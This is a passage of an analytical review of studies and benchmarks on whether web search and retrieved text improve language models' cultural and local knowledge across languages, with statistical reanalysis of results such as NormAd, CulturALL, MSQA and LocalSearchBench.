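About 2,600 more questions came from *NormAd* (2024), which tests whether models can adapt to different social norms. Each question is a very short story about manners, and the model has to judge whether a character behaved acceptably, with "neither" as a third option. In one, Sarah arrives at a gathering in Egypt and greets everyone individually before she sits down. In the country version, the model is told only where the story takes place, and in the other it is also told the value that applies, which for Sarah is respect and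 modesty in dealing with people.

Gemini did better with search in both versions. If search changed the outcome on 10% to 30% of the stories, the same calculation as before gives a gain of about 5 to 8 points when the prompt gave the country but not the value, and 2 to 4 points when it gave both. The smaller gain makes sense, since a prompt that gives the value already contains part of what a search might find.

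The collection gave mixed results here. When GPT-4o mini was given only the country, it did best with texts that had passed the relevance check, but when it was also given the value, it did best with no texts. The retrieved texts often described the right country but a different situation, or the right situation in another country, which sometimes led the models to a wrong answer. The relevance check removed only some of these texts.

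### Search and stereotypes

About 4,600 questions tested whether a model avoids stereotypes. A typical item describes a person as a fighter and offers four nationalities (Albanian, Afghan, Filipino and Guyanese), one of which matches a common stereotype. Only a question mark counts as correct, and the prompt tells the model to give that answer if it is unsure.

Gemini without any outside text scored highest of all the combinations. With search, its score fell sharply and it chose the stereotyped nationality considerably more often. The test statistic, 63.19, is almost ten times the one for BLEnD. The share of answers that changed, c, must be at least as large as the drop in accuracy, so the formula gives a drop of at least 46 points. Search probably lowered accuracy on this test by far more than it raised accuracy on the other two.

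The collection did much less harm, even though it contained thousands of explicit stereotypes. When the query left out the answer options and the retrieved texts were not checked for relevance, the three models' average score was significantly better with the texts than without them. With this collection, the relevance check made scores worse. It may have kept the sentences about stereotypes, which are on topic, and removed harmless ones, but the researchers did not test this.

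Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues take the result as a sign that text from the web can reinforce a model's biases. Li, Luo and colleagues warn of the same problem in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* and study it with Wikipedia documents about territorial disputes in 49 languages. But the model may instead stop abstaining simply because it has search results to use. These questions have no correct answer, so the model should abstain. A page that connects Afghans with fighting suggests an answer, and a service designed to base answers on search results may push the model to give one. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the model pages unrelated to nationality and checking whether it still stops abstaining.

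The test also sent every question to the search service. A system that lets the model decide whether to search might not look up the nationality of an unnamed fighter, which would avoid most of this harm.

### Stories and cultural fluency

For the last test, the researchers turned five BLEnD questions and five NormAd questions into requests for stories, each set in one of the ten countries. For each of the 100 requests, Gemini wrote three stories with each of three methods: no help, checked texts from the collection, and search. Nine people from each country rated stories about their own country from 0 to 4 for how culturally informed they were. The raters saw the stories in random order and did not know which method had produced each one.

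The average ratings hardly differed between the methods (F = 0.18, p = 0.827), and no method did noticeably better for particular countries (p = 0.651). With 90 raters giving 30 ratings each, the study had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect of f = 0.2, conventionally between small and medium, but it could have missed a smaller one.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues conclude that there are two kinds of cultural awareness. One is knowing facts about a culture, which multiple-choice tests measure and outside text can improve. The other, which they call cultural fluency, is writing and speaking like someone who has lived in the culture. The distinction is reasonable, because a person can learn from a web page that Ethiopian Coffee is a football club without knowing how its supporters talk about it.

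The story task is a poor test of the distinction, though. Raters scored how informed a story was, so if search had added accurate local facts, the ratings should have risen even if the writing was no more fluent. The requests also didn't require such facts. For example, a BLEnD question about the age at which most people start working became a request for a story about a typical person starting a first job, which a writer can finish without mentioning an age.

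Search also sometimes made Gemini write a summary of the topic instead of a story, a failure that had little to do with culture. Raters scored these replies low, which pulled down the average for search. The remaining stories might have done slightly better than those written without search, but the researchers do not report that comparison.

The sample stories about a family meal in Mexico show how little room there was for improvement. The researchers call the one written without help far more generic than the others because it names fewer dishes and games. But it does include mole poblano, roasting chiles and tequila, and the version with search adds pan dulce, enchiladas verdes and pozole. All three stories have characters named Miguel and Sofia and a sunset, so a reader from Mexico could easily find them equally stale.

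The study used only English, so it left out much of what fluency in a culture involves and did not measure how much search helps in other languages. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of search in eleven languages with MSQA.

### Curated collections in 2026

Several teams built new cultural collections for SemEval-2026, one of a series of competitions in which research groups test their systems on the same language task. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended BLEnD to more than 30 language-culture pairs. The organisers base their main results on the newly added pairs, because developers may have trained recent models on the original questions, which have been public since 2024.

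*Simorgh at SemEval-2026 task 7* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) describes a system that scores each text by a mix of words shared with the question (40%) and similarity in meaning (60%), and raises the score by 30% if the text mentions the region in the question. The system gives the five highest-scoring texts to Qwen3-14B, an open model, and picks whichever of the four options the model rates most probable. Simorgh came 11th of the 12 ranked teams on the multiple-choice questions.

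| System | Outside text | Average accuracy on the new multiple-choice sets |
|---|---|---|
| GUIR (winner) | None described | 94.81% |
| GPT-4.1, organisers' baseline | None | 92.69% |
| Qwen model, organisers' baseline | None | 89.59% |
| CultRAG | Knowledge base | 82.72% |
| Models without Borders | Web pages chosen by place and language | 82.25% |
| Simorgh | Collection weighted by region | 77.02% |

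The teams used different models, so the table does not show that retrieval lowers accuracy. Bayrami Asl Tekanlou and colleagues credit retrieval with more even results across languages, but they report no run of the same model without it, so how much it helped Simorgh is unknown. The CultRAG team did make that comparison and found that retrieval improved results for Japan and Ethiopia but sometimes lowered them for the United Kingdom and the United States, much like the pattern that appears in Google's figures.

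Models have much more room to improve on short-answer questions, where they cannot rule out foreign options. The winning team, king001, gave GPT-5.2 passages from a collection of regional knowledge and averaged 59.5%, the same as the older GPT-4.1 with no passages. King001 scored about 10 points higher than GPT-4.1 in Basque and 14 lower in Singaporean Tamil. Bogdanova, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FLANS at SemEval-2026 Task 7*, combined retrieval with small open models and averaged 24.5%. Their scores were close to zero in six language sets, which looks more like a fault in the system than a lack of knowledge. The scoring is strict, since an answer has to match one that the annotators gave. Human judges rated the GUIR team's Persian answers 18 points higher than the automatic scorer did.

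Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, made their collection by asking a larger model, GPT-4o, what people in five countries do in everyday situations. They linked its replies into a graph of if-then steps, such as those from a marriage proposal to the wedding. The graph gives small models access to knowledge stored in GPT-4o's parameters, but it cannot supply a custom that GPT-4o never learned.

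They tested twelve small models on multiple-choice questions about Indonesian and Arab culture. With material from the graph, average accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.2 points on the Indonesian questions. On the Arab questions, the change ranged from −1.5 to +0.4 points, depending on the kind of material. Some models changed much more than the average. With Arabic statements from the graph, one version of Qwen2.5 rose from 49.3% to 59.6% on the Arab questions, while a version of Gemma 2 fell from 57.3% to 42.9%.

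Two raters per country scored English stories set in China, Indonesia and Egypt, and in every country they gave all three models higher marks for cultural relevance when the models had a chain of steps from the graph. The Google team found no such effect with far more raters. This may partly be because a chain of steps gives a model a sequence of events to follow, whereas most of the Google collection consisted of encyclopedia summaries and names. The models also differed, and two raters are very few. Results for stories in the local languages were mixed, with a clear gain for one model in Indonesian and slight losses for others in Arabic.

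Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering*, report that a graph of facts about Latin America removed 72% of a model's errors on multiple-choice questions about the region, and 78% when they built the graph with the test in mind. Ordinary retrieval did somewhat better still. The 78% probably overstates how much such a graph would help with questions its builders had not anticipated. In the Google study, search removed 35% of Gemini's errors on Ethiopia, and the purpose-built collection removed about 7%.

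## CulturALL: search on everyday tasks that need local knowledge

The multiple-choice questions about everyday life in the Google study each ask for one local fact. People with a practical problem usually have to combine such a fact with the details of their own situation. For their test *CulturALL*, Lin, Lyu and colleagues (April 2026) collected 2,610 questions of this more practical kind, in 14 languages and about 51 countries and regions. They tested eight leading models from August 2025 in 15 settings. They ran three of the models both with and without search, keeping the other settings the same, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly did better with search.

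### What the questions look like

Each item has a short scenario, a question about it and a brief answer that a grader can check. Topics include food, finance and pets. Annotators wrote in the main language of the place and left out explicit hints, so a model has to infer the country from the wording and details. In one Chinese item, the model has to identify a festival that falls in late August, recall what different flowers mean, and combine the two to answer. A web page may explain the festival or the flowers, but it probably won't cover the whole situation.

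Lin and colleagues adapted some of their questions from six older tests, including *MultiNRC* (Fabbri, Mares and colleagues, 2025). One Spanish question from MultiNRC asks which dates a traveller should fly to and from Cancún in 2026 to be there for the Día de la Candelaria and have two full weekends at the beach. The expected answer is to fly out on Friday 30 January and back on Monday 9 February. The model has to know that Candelaria is on 2 February, which it can find by searching, then work out that this is a Monday in 2026 and fit two weekends around it.

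The question has at least one other good answer. Flying out on Friday 23 January and back on Tuesday 3 February also covers the festival and two full weekends, but a grader following the answer key would mark it wrong.

### How the team found and hardened them

Annotators drew on their own experience and on questions their colleagues had written in other languages. GPT-4o drafted more questions from the older tests and from 3,518 web pages, mostly posts on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. The team searched that site in Chinese for every country, so some of the material about places such as Serbia comes from posts for Chinese readers. Search might help much more with questions drafted from posts, which have at least one written source online, than with questions about customs an annotator remembered, which may have none. Lin and colleagues do not report results separately for these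 two groups.

Annotators tried each draft question on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen-Max. If at least two models answered correctly, the annotators tried to make the question harder. They might replace Hong Kong with the MacLehose Trail, a hiking route there, or ask about the entry rules for Hong Kong and Bangkok in one question. The team later removed every question that all 15 runs got right. Selecting questions that models get wrong tends to exaggerate the gain from search.

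The answer key depends on 15 volunteer annotators, two for Chinese and one for each of the other languages. Chinese annotators who had learned Korean, Spanish, English or Japanese wrote the items in those languages, and the one who wrote the Japanese items had lived in Japan for a year. Annotators checked each other's work, but someone checking a Khmer item probably had to rely on the English translation.

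### Which differences are larger than chance

The table shows the three pairs of runs. The last column is the standard error of the change, which is roughly how much the change would typically vary if the team repeated the test with new, similar questions.

| Model | Without search | With search | Change | Extra correct answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.89% | 44.48% | +6.59 points | +172 | 0.6–1.4 points |
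| qwen-max | 18.97% | 19.31% | +0.34 points | +9 | 0.6–1.1 points |
| qwen3-235b | 23.68% | 22.49% | −1.19 points | −31 | 0.6–1.2 points |

The standard error is √((c − d²)/n), where the symbols mean the same as in the t-test formula for the Google study. Lin and colleagues report only totals, so c, the share of questions whose outcome changed, is unknown. The lower figures assume that search changed the outcome on 10% of the questions. The higher figures assume that a model's answers with search were unrelated to its answers without it, which is surely too pessimistic.

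Gemini's gain is almost five standard errors even on the pessimistic assumption, so it is real. It is probably between 4 and 9 points. The gain for qwen-max is less than one standard error. The loss for qwen3-235b is between one and two standard errors, which is weak evidence that search did harm. Both Qwen results rule out a gain as large as Gemini's.

Lin and colleagues conclude that web search plays a "critical role", but they base this on one model. They ran GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 only without search and Gemini 2.5 Flash only with it. Even with search, Gemini got more than half of the questions wrong.

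### Gemini's gain by difficulty

Lin and colleagues sorted the questions by how many of the 15 runs had answered them correctly. Hard questions had at most four correct runs, medium questions had five to nine, and easy questions had ten to fourteen. The last column below gives a lower bound on the share of Gemini's wrong answers that search corrected.

| Tier | Questions | Without search | With search | Gain | Wrong answers corrected, at least |
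|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1,440 | 10.07% | 18.47% | +8.40 points | 9% |
| Medium | 700 | 59.57% | 65.71% | +6.14 points | 15% |
| Easy | 470 | 90.85% | 92.55% | +1.70 points | 19% |

Gemini gained most from search on the hard questions, mainly because it had far more wrong answers to correct there. Search corrected at least 121 of its 1,295 wrong answers on the hard questions and at least 8 of 43 on the easy ones. The gain on the easy questions is so small that it could be due to chance.

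The tiers are also a poor guide to which questions need search, because the runs being compared helped to define them. If only Gemini's three runs with search (two of Gemini 2.5 Pro and one of Gemini 2.5 Flash) answer a question correctly, the question counts as hard. The hard tier therefore collects questions on which only Gemini's search worked, which raises the gain there. A fairer split would use models that are not in the comparison.

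### Search or longer reasoning

Gemini 2.5 Pro can write shorter or longer reasoning before it answers. With search on, it scored 39.27% when the researchers limited its reasoning to 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and 44.48% when it could decide how long to reason. Longer reasoning therefore added 5.21 points and search added 6.59, a difference too small to say which matters more.

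| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens of reasoning | not run | 39.27% |
| Length left to the model | 37.89% | 44.48% |

More reasoning barely changed the other models' scores. GPT-5 scored 37.24%, 37.20% and 37.59% at low, medium and high effort. Claude Opus 4 scored 36.48% with reasoning switched off and 36.70% with up to 1,024 reasoning tokens. Lin and colleagues suggest that these models may not reason well enough over several steps to benefit.

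Another explanation is that GPT-5 and Claude had no search results to reason about. If a model doesn't know when a festival falls, thinking longer about travel dates won't help much. However, Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helps models recall rare facts, so one might still have expected some gain from switching it on in Claude. The table lacks a run of Gemini with little reasoning and no search, which would show whether reasoning helped Gemini by itself or only when it had pages to read.

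### Why search did so little for the Qwen models

Lin and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models have not had enough training in using search results. If search turned 14% of each model's right answers into wrong ones, as it did for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Kale's test, it would have corrected about 19% of Gemini's wrong answers, 4% of qwen-max's and 3% of qwen3-235b's. On the hard questions, both Qwen models did slightly worse with search, although each had more than 1,350 wrong answers that search could have corrected.

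Search probably changed few of the models' answers. Without search, qwen3-235b answered 316 of the 470 easy questions correctly, and with search it answered 306. If search had spoiled half of the 316 right answers, it would have had to correct nearly all of the 154 wrong ones to end up that close. A model that used search results badly would probably have lost many of its right answers, as Pandey's small models did. These models may instead have seldom searched or mostly ignored what they found, because of either poor training or the settings of the search tool.

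The search engines may also have differed, since Gemini's own tool uses Google and the Qwen models presumably used something else. Lin and colleagues do not describe the tools or say how often each model searched. Gemini also had more knowledge before searching, which may have helped it write queries and recognise a good page. Giving Gemini and the Qwen models the same pages would show whether the Qwen models are worse at using them.

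### Asking the same questions in English

The team also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the questions in English translation, with search on and its reasoning unrestricted. Accuracy fell from 44.48% to 36.40%. This drop of 8.08 points is about six standard errors and larger than the gain from search. Lin and colleagues suspect that translation loses cultural context carried by the original language.

The annotators deliberately didn't name the country, so the language was often one of the main clues to it. One example topic is the colour that marks a rising share price on trading screens, which is red in mainland China and green in the United States. A model can guess that a question in Chinese is about China, but the same question in English points to the wrong country. If the drop comes mostly from this missing information, adding the country's name to the translation should undo much of it. Gemini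 may also have searched in English and missed local pages, a separate problem that running it without search would have removed.

Fabbri and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, got a different result with MultiNRC. Native speakers wrote 1,055 questions in French, Spanish and Chinese, and the researchers kept only those that at least three of five strong models had failed. Bilingual annotators then wrote English versions of 580 of them, with instructions to preserve each question's logic and keep it solvable. The researchers tested 14 models, apparently without search. The figures below are the average change in accuracy when the question was in English.

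| Original language | Maths set in a local context | Cultural reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| French | +1.0 points | −5.0 points |
| Spanish | +19.1 points | +3.5 points |
| Chinese | +12.5 points | +1.4 points |

In MultiNRC, translating the questions into English raised scores by about 12 points in maths and did not change them in cultural reasoning, weighted by the number of questions. The results for single models are noisy because each cell has only about 100 questions. But over all 580 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that lost 8 points in CulturALL, did about as well in English as in the original languages. MultiNRC's translators had to preserve whatever a solver needs, so the contrast fits the idea that CulturALL's translations lost a clue about which country a question concerned.

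Fabbri and colleagues think that models recall the facts behind a maths problem more reliably in English, but often lack the details behind the cultural questions in any language. In one French example, a person has lost four green banknotes and a silver coin with a gold rim. OpenAI's o3 identified the coin as a two-euro piece when given the question in French, but correctly as a one-euro piece when given it in English.

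Translation may also make some questions easier. A Spanish question concerns a fridge for sale in Tijuana at 20 "milagritos", tax included. The buyer will make 12 monthly payments, each equal to the tax in that price, and then get back the tax on the total paid. The expected answer of 16,355.56 pesos comes out only if a milagrito is a thousand pesos and the tax is the 8% that applies near the border. The tax in 20,000 pesos is then 1,481.48, twelve payments come to 17,777.78, and taking 8% off that leaves 16,355.56. A translator who writes "20,000 pesos" removes the need to know the Mexican slang. The researchers kept questions that models had failed in the original language, which may also favour English, but that would apply to the cultural questions too.

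### When the missing information is in a video

Search helps even less when a model cannot identify what it is shown. *MINERVA-CULTURAL*, a Google DeepMind test (Singh, Nagrani and colleagues, January 2026), has 2,400 questions about 540 videos of sports, festivals, cooking and other local activities. Experts in 18 countries or language regions wrote the questions in the language of the video. The guidelines ruled out questions that someone could answer from general knowledge, the sound alone or a single frame.

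One sample question is about a match of kabaddi, a contact sport popular in India in which players take turns raiding the other team's half. It asks how many empty raids, meaning raids that scored nothing, took place in the first half between an injury to a Nilgiri Knights player and the first time a team asked for a review. The answer is five. A model can look up what an empty raid is, but it still has to find both moments in the video and count the empty raids between them.

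GPT-5 scored 42.2% without search and 44.8% with it, a gain of only about two or three standard errors. People from each region, who could use web search but not language models, scored 95.22%.

An error analysis used Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn each expert's written solution into a chain of necessary observations and inferences, then find the steps a model had missed. When a model failed a step, it received the correct information and tried again, which exposed later mistakes as well. About three-quarters of the errors were visual, such as looking at the wrong part of the video or missing an object. GPT-5 made only 6.8 errors of missing knowledge per 100 questions in this analysis, which leaves little for search to correct. In a separate test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 35.9% with 128 reasoning tokens to 45.9% with about 2,000.

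The error counts are approximate because a model assigned the labels, though people agreed with 88.5% of them in a check of 60 questions. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate a failure to recognise something local from an ordinary failure to see it. For example, a model that miscounts raids may understand kabaddi but be bad at counting in videos.

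## MSQA: search on local facts in eleven languages

CulturALL and the video test both require a model to combine a local fact with something else, such as a travel plan or a count of raids. Each MSQA question asks for a single local fact, which should suit a search engine better. Chen and colleagues, including researchers at ByteDance and Nanjing University, tested 21 models on the July 2026 version without search, and a few of them with search as well. Two models gained 4 to 5 points from search and a third gained nothing.

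### How the team wrote and checked the questions

MSQA has 1,064 questions: 151 in English, 150 in Chinese and between 80 and 95 in each of nine other languages (Thai, Russian, Korean, French, Japanese, Malay, Indonesian, Portuguese and Spanish). Native speakers read sources in their own language, from encyclopedias and legal databases to regional forums and folklore sites, then wrote questions with one short answer that does not change over time. One Malay question, about the burial customs of the Murut Kolor people, is how many times mourners strike the taliwi gong at the end for a man and for a woman. A Russian one is where and when the first congress of doctors from the Tver local councils opened (Tver, 7 June 1871).

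Every MSQA question links to at least one source. An automated check looked for outside evidence that the answer was right, and a language model looked for ambiguous wording. Reviewers fluent in the language then compared the answer with the source and added one or two more sources where they could. If search fails to help on MSQA, the lack of a written source can't be the reason, as it might be for some CulturALL questions, which may rest on customs that only an annotator remembered.

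MSQA contains some mistakes. In a list of sample questions that models got wrong, the expected answer for the year Brazil was raised to the rank of a kingdom is 1916, but the correct year is 1815. A model that searched and found the right date would be marked wrong. Another sample, at least in its shortened form, asks for "the" Brazilian idiom that expresses anger and irritation, but there are several.

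The team also tried candidate questions on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and ByteDance's Doubao, five times each. Reviewers rechecked any question that a model got right more than three times and could rewrite or replace it. This probably slightly lowers the scores of later models from the same three developers compared with Google's and Anthropic's.

### Closed-book scores

Each of the 21 models answered every question five times, in the question's language. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the answers by checking whether they contained the expected fact. Human annotators agreed with its marking on 98% of 600 sampled answers, and on 98% of the 200 that Gemini had written itself.

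Chen and colleagues rank the models by an F-score. If c is the share of correct answers and a the share of abstentions, it works out as

F = c / (1 − a/2)

An abstention therefore counts as half a question, so it lowers a model's score less than a wrong answer does. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 68.7 (67.9% correct) and GPT-5.5 second with 55.6 (55.1% correct). The weakest models scored about 26. The table gives F-scores for a few models in six of the eleven languages.

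| Model | All | French | Portuguese | Russian | Thai | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.7 | 79.7 | 70.7 | 77.1 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6 | 66.5 | 59.4 | 65.3 | 58.5 | 48.0 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.8 | 67.8 | 50.0 | 59.0 | 51.0 | 35.5 | 43.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.0 | 68.9 | 67.3 | 30.8 | 16.9 | 42.0 | 11.3 |
| Doubao-2.0-Pro-H | 44.3 | 48.0 | 56.1 | 39.8 | 30.9 | 27.6 | 55.7 |

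Claude Opus 4.7 has the widest spread across languages, from 68.9 in French to 11.3 in Chinese. Chen and colleagues treat this as a sign of patchy cultural knowledge, but the model may have abstained on most of the Chinese and Thai questions. It abstained on 38.8% of all questions, against 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 also scored 43.9 in Chinese and 51.0 in Thai, and it would be odd if Anthropic's next version had lost most of that knowledge. The team did not publish abstentions by language, which would show whether abstention explains the low scores.

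Doubao, a Chinese company's model, came second to Gemini in Chinese but was far behind the leaders in Japanese and Thai. This spread is easier to attribute to differences in knowledge, because Doubao abstained on only about 3% of questions. The table is better for comparing models within a language than for comparing languages, since the Japanese set has more questions about remote history and the Thai and Portuguese sets have more easy ones.

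Models were also poor at recognizing when they were wrong. When Chen and colleagues asked them to state their confidence, most were right only 20% to 50% of the time on answers they rated above 90%. A model this overconfident would skip many of the searches it needs.

### One search pipeline for several models

For the search experiment, the team ran one web-search pipeline outside the models and gave each model the results in the same format. This makes the models easier to compare, though it may not show how well each would do with its own vendor's search tool. The prompt told the models to weigh the results against their own memory and give the answer they judged most correct, whereas Pandey's standard prompt told small models to answer from the supplied text. The experiment leaves out Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, because the team could not connect it to the pipeline.

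With search, GPT-5.2 and Doubao-2.0-lite gained 4 to 5 points, and DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 18.5%. If the team used all 1,064 questions, the standard error of each change is about 1 to 1.7 points, so the two gains are probably real and DeepSeek's true gain is unlikely to exceed about 3 points. A gain of 4 to 5 points means search corrected at least 5% to 9% of a model's wrong answers. In Kale's test of easily found facts, search corrected 67% of Claude Haiku 4.5's wrong answers.

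DeepSeek's 18.5% seems inconsistent with the main results, where the same model answered 39.0% correctly without search. Chen and colleagues do not explain the difference in the main text or in the appendix on the retrieval experiment. They may have used only some of the questions. Even using only the hard ones might not account for the whole difference, since eight models averaged 38.9 on those and 54.7 on the rest, a gap of 16 points, and DeepSeek's score is more than 20 points lower than in the main results. Stricter marking could also have lowered the score, as could the prompt, which asked for only the answer and may have cut short the reasoning that helps models recall rare facts.

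DeepSeek's result is weak evidence that search is useless to it, because the drop is still unexplained. Whatever halved its no-search score may also have kept it from using the pages search returned.

### Translating the questions into English

A second experiment crossed search with translation. Chen and colleagues asked the questions in their original language and in English, with and without search.

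| Language of the question | Without search | With search | Search gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.1 | 25.9 | +4.8 points |
| English translation | 25.5 | 25.8 | +0.3 points |

Translation alone added 4.4 points and search alone added 4.8, but the two together added only 4.7. Chen and colleagues do not say which model or models produced these scores. The starting score of 21.1 is lower than the score of any of the 21 models in the main test, so the unexplained drop seems to affect this experiment too.

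Chen and colleagues also looked for English pages that directly answer the 913 non-English questions and found them for 43, or 4.7%. If translated questions lead to English queries that mostly return English pages, search would find few answers, which fits the gain of 0.3 points. They call their audit conservative and do not describe how they searched, so the true share could be higher, but it would have to be many times higher for English pages to cover most of the test.

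Translation helped without search, perhaps because the model understands English better. The missing English pages cannot explain that gain. But in CulturALL, translation lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, probably because it removed a clue to the country. MSQA's questions tend to name their subject, as in "Em Portugal, como se chama..." ("In Portugal, what is the name of..."), and probably lose less information when translated.

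### Did search miss the page, or did the model misread it?

Chen and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the small gains. Search engines may poorly index the pages that contain rare local facts, or the model may get the right page but fail to connect it with the question. They don't report how much each contributes. They could have checked how often the retrieved text contained the expected answer, as Mallen and colleagues did for PopQA. They also had a source link for every question, so they could have given the models that page as an oracle test.

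The audit of English pages supports the first reason for searches in English, but it doesn't show how well search engines cover pages in Thai or Malay. The uneven gains support the second reason. If all the models received comparable search results and only some improved, the difference must come from how they used those results. DeepSeek also had many wrong answers to correct. But this argument relies on the one figure in the experiment that nobody has explained.

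A better-documented comparison comes from China. In *LocalSearchBench*, He, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested models on 900 questions about restaurants, shops, hotels and other services in nine Chinese cities. The questions need several steps, such as finding a venue near an event and then a restaurant near the venue. The researchers, most of them at the local-services company Meituan, built an index of 1.35 million merchants. They tested three models with no tools, with the index, and with the index and web search through the search engine Baidu.

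| Model | No tools | Local index | Local index and web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.3% | 23.1% | 32.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 7.9% | 23.9% | 32.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.8% | 27.0% | 35.6% |

The index added about 17 points and web search another 9. The table shows that models do much better with an index that holds the facts they need, but not how often an ordinary search engine would miss those facts. The researchers did not test web search alone, and they decided in advance which steps of a question needed the index and which needed the web. They had also rewritten merchants' names, addresses and phone numbers for privacy, and a language model had filled in many other details, so no web page could contain those answers.

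LocalSearchBench has more to offer on what happens after a model gets a good index. The index usually ranked a right merchant at or near the top, at least for the queries that the researchers had written. Even so, DeepSeek-V3.2, the best of the models, got 73% of the questions wrong with the index and 64% wrong with both tools. Three experts went through its 580 failures with both tools:

- In 38.6%, it used the tools badly, for example by searching the web for a merchant or stopping too soon.
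- In 30.9%, it had no clear plan for the steps.
- In 11.7%, its query left out an important condition.
- In 18.8%, it got lost in long or irrelevant results.

Only the last group is a reading problem. In most of the others, the model had looked in the wrong place or for the wrong thing, which Chen and colleagues' two reasons don't cover. Planning should matter less in MSQA, because its questions are simpler and each asks for one fact.

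He and colleagues also varied how many rounds of searching DeepSeek could do. Accuracy rose from 30.6% with two rounds to 35.6% with five, then fell to 32.4% with eight. Because the questions were the same at every setting, this decline is better evidence that too much searching does harm than the drop Kale saw with each extra search, which could have come from harder questions. But a drop of 3 points on 900 questions is not far outside what chance could produce.

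### Why search helped so much on French quiz questions

Mosolova and Seddah (2026) found much larger gains in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, a study from the French research institute Inria. They collected 8,640 French quiz questions with four options each, on 288 topics from Harry Potter to Belgian beers. One question is about the colour of the label on a bottle of Delirium Tremens, a Belgian beer, and all 30 open models they tested got it wrong. When they gave two small models a DuckDuckGo search tool, accuracy rose from 47% to 79% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 51% to 63% for Llama-3.1-8B.

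If nothing else changed between the runs, search must have corrected at least 60% of Qwen's wrong answers and 24% of Llama's, but the way the models answered also changed. In the runs without search, Mosolova and Seddah took the option to which a model gave the highest probability of the four, without having the model write anything. With search, the models worked as agents that wrote queries and read results. Mosolova and Seddah also repeated the no-search test with each model's chat template, the format in which it normally receives a user's message, and the scores changed a great deal.

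| Model | No search, plain text | No search, chat format | With search | Gain over plain text | Gain over chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 34% | 79% | +32 points | +45 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 59% | 63% | +12 points | +4 points |

With the chat format, Llama's gain from search shrinks to 4 points, about what GPT-5.2 gained on MSQA. Qwen's gain grows to 45 points, but its score without search is 34%, not far above the 25% it would get by guessing, probably because it does badly when it cannot reason before answering. The run with search took 30 hours for Qwen and 4 hours for Llama on the same type of chip, which suggests that Qwen wrote far more. Some of Qwen's improvement may therefore come from reasoning. A run in which the models could write freely but not search would show how much.

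Even allowing for all this, Qwen's gain is too large for the baseline alone to explain, and several differences from MSQA could account for it. Fan sites and shops cover the films and brands in the quiz questions, while a Murut burial custom may have only a single page. By the researchers' count, 79% of the quiz topics appear at least 100,000 times in the training data of one open model, OLMo 3. The quiz's four options also help, because a model can look up each one and rule out those that don't fit, whereas MSQA questions have no options. The agents could also write their own queries and try again. Mosolova and Seddah think this explains the gap between the two models, because Qwen is newer and its developers trained it to use tools.

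The search engine may also have found the quizzes. The questions come from OpenQuizzDB, a free public website, and a search for the exact wording could turn up the answer. Mosolova and Seddah checked training data for the same problem and found only 214 mentions of the site in a large web collection. They do not report a similar check of the search results.

In Pandey's test, Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate with retrieved passages, but those passages usually lacked the answer and the marking was stricter. The same model can gain or lose accuracy from retrieval, depending on which passages it reads and how researchers mark its answers.

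### Is local knowledge easier to reach in English?

Mosolova and Seddah asked 3,300 of their questions in six European languages. On average, a model answered 52% of them correctly in some languages and incorrectly in others. Part of this is luck, since a model guessing at random among four options would do the same on 82% of the questions. But the effect of language also shows up in other tests. In *Do You Know About My Nation?*, Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues tested eight models in seven languages on the geography, culture and history of nine countries, and found considerable differences in the models' access to the facts.

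*The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, June 2026) tries to explain such differences by testing 79 models in 13 languages. A model may do worse in Greek than in English because it handles Greek less well, even if it recalls more about Greece in Greek. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues asked culture-neutral questions and questions about local culture, each in both English and the local language. All the questions were multiple-choice, and the models had no search.

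The two kinds of question differ in difficulty, so the researchers did not compare raw accuracy. They used a Rasch model, a standard method in educational testing, which gives each question a difficulty b and each language model an ability θ for each kind of question and language. The chance of a correct answer is then

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

From the abilities they calculated three gaps:

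- The global gap is ability in the local language minus ability in English on culture-neutral questions. It measures how well the model handles the language.
- The local gap is the same difference on questions about local culture.
- The knowledge gap is the local gap minus the global gap.

The global gap was negative for every model and language in the main results and averaged −0.79. At that average, a question that a model has a 50% chance of answering in English would have a 31% chance in the local language. The local gap averaged +0.48 for Chinese and +0.42 for French but was negative for most of the other languages. The knowledge gap was positive in 98% of cases. For Chinese, the global gap was −0.44, so the knowledge gap was about +0.92. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often know more about a culture in its own language but that weaker command of the language hides this.

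The 98% figure may partly reflect how the team built the test. The culture-neutral questions come from an English test that others had translated into the local languages. The cultural questions come from local exams and similar sources, and the team translated them into English. If models do better on original questions than on translations, perhaps because the wording is more natural or because they saw the questions in training, the global gap shrinks and the local gap grows. The knowledge gap would then be positive even if models know no more in one language than another. Native speakers checked the English translations and removed poor ones, but that would not remove an advantage from having seen the original.

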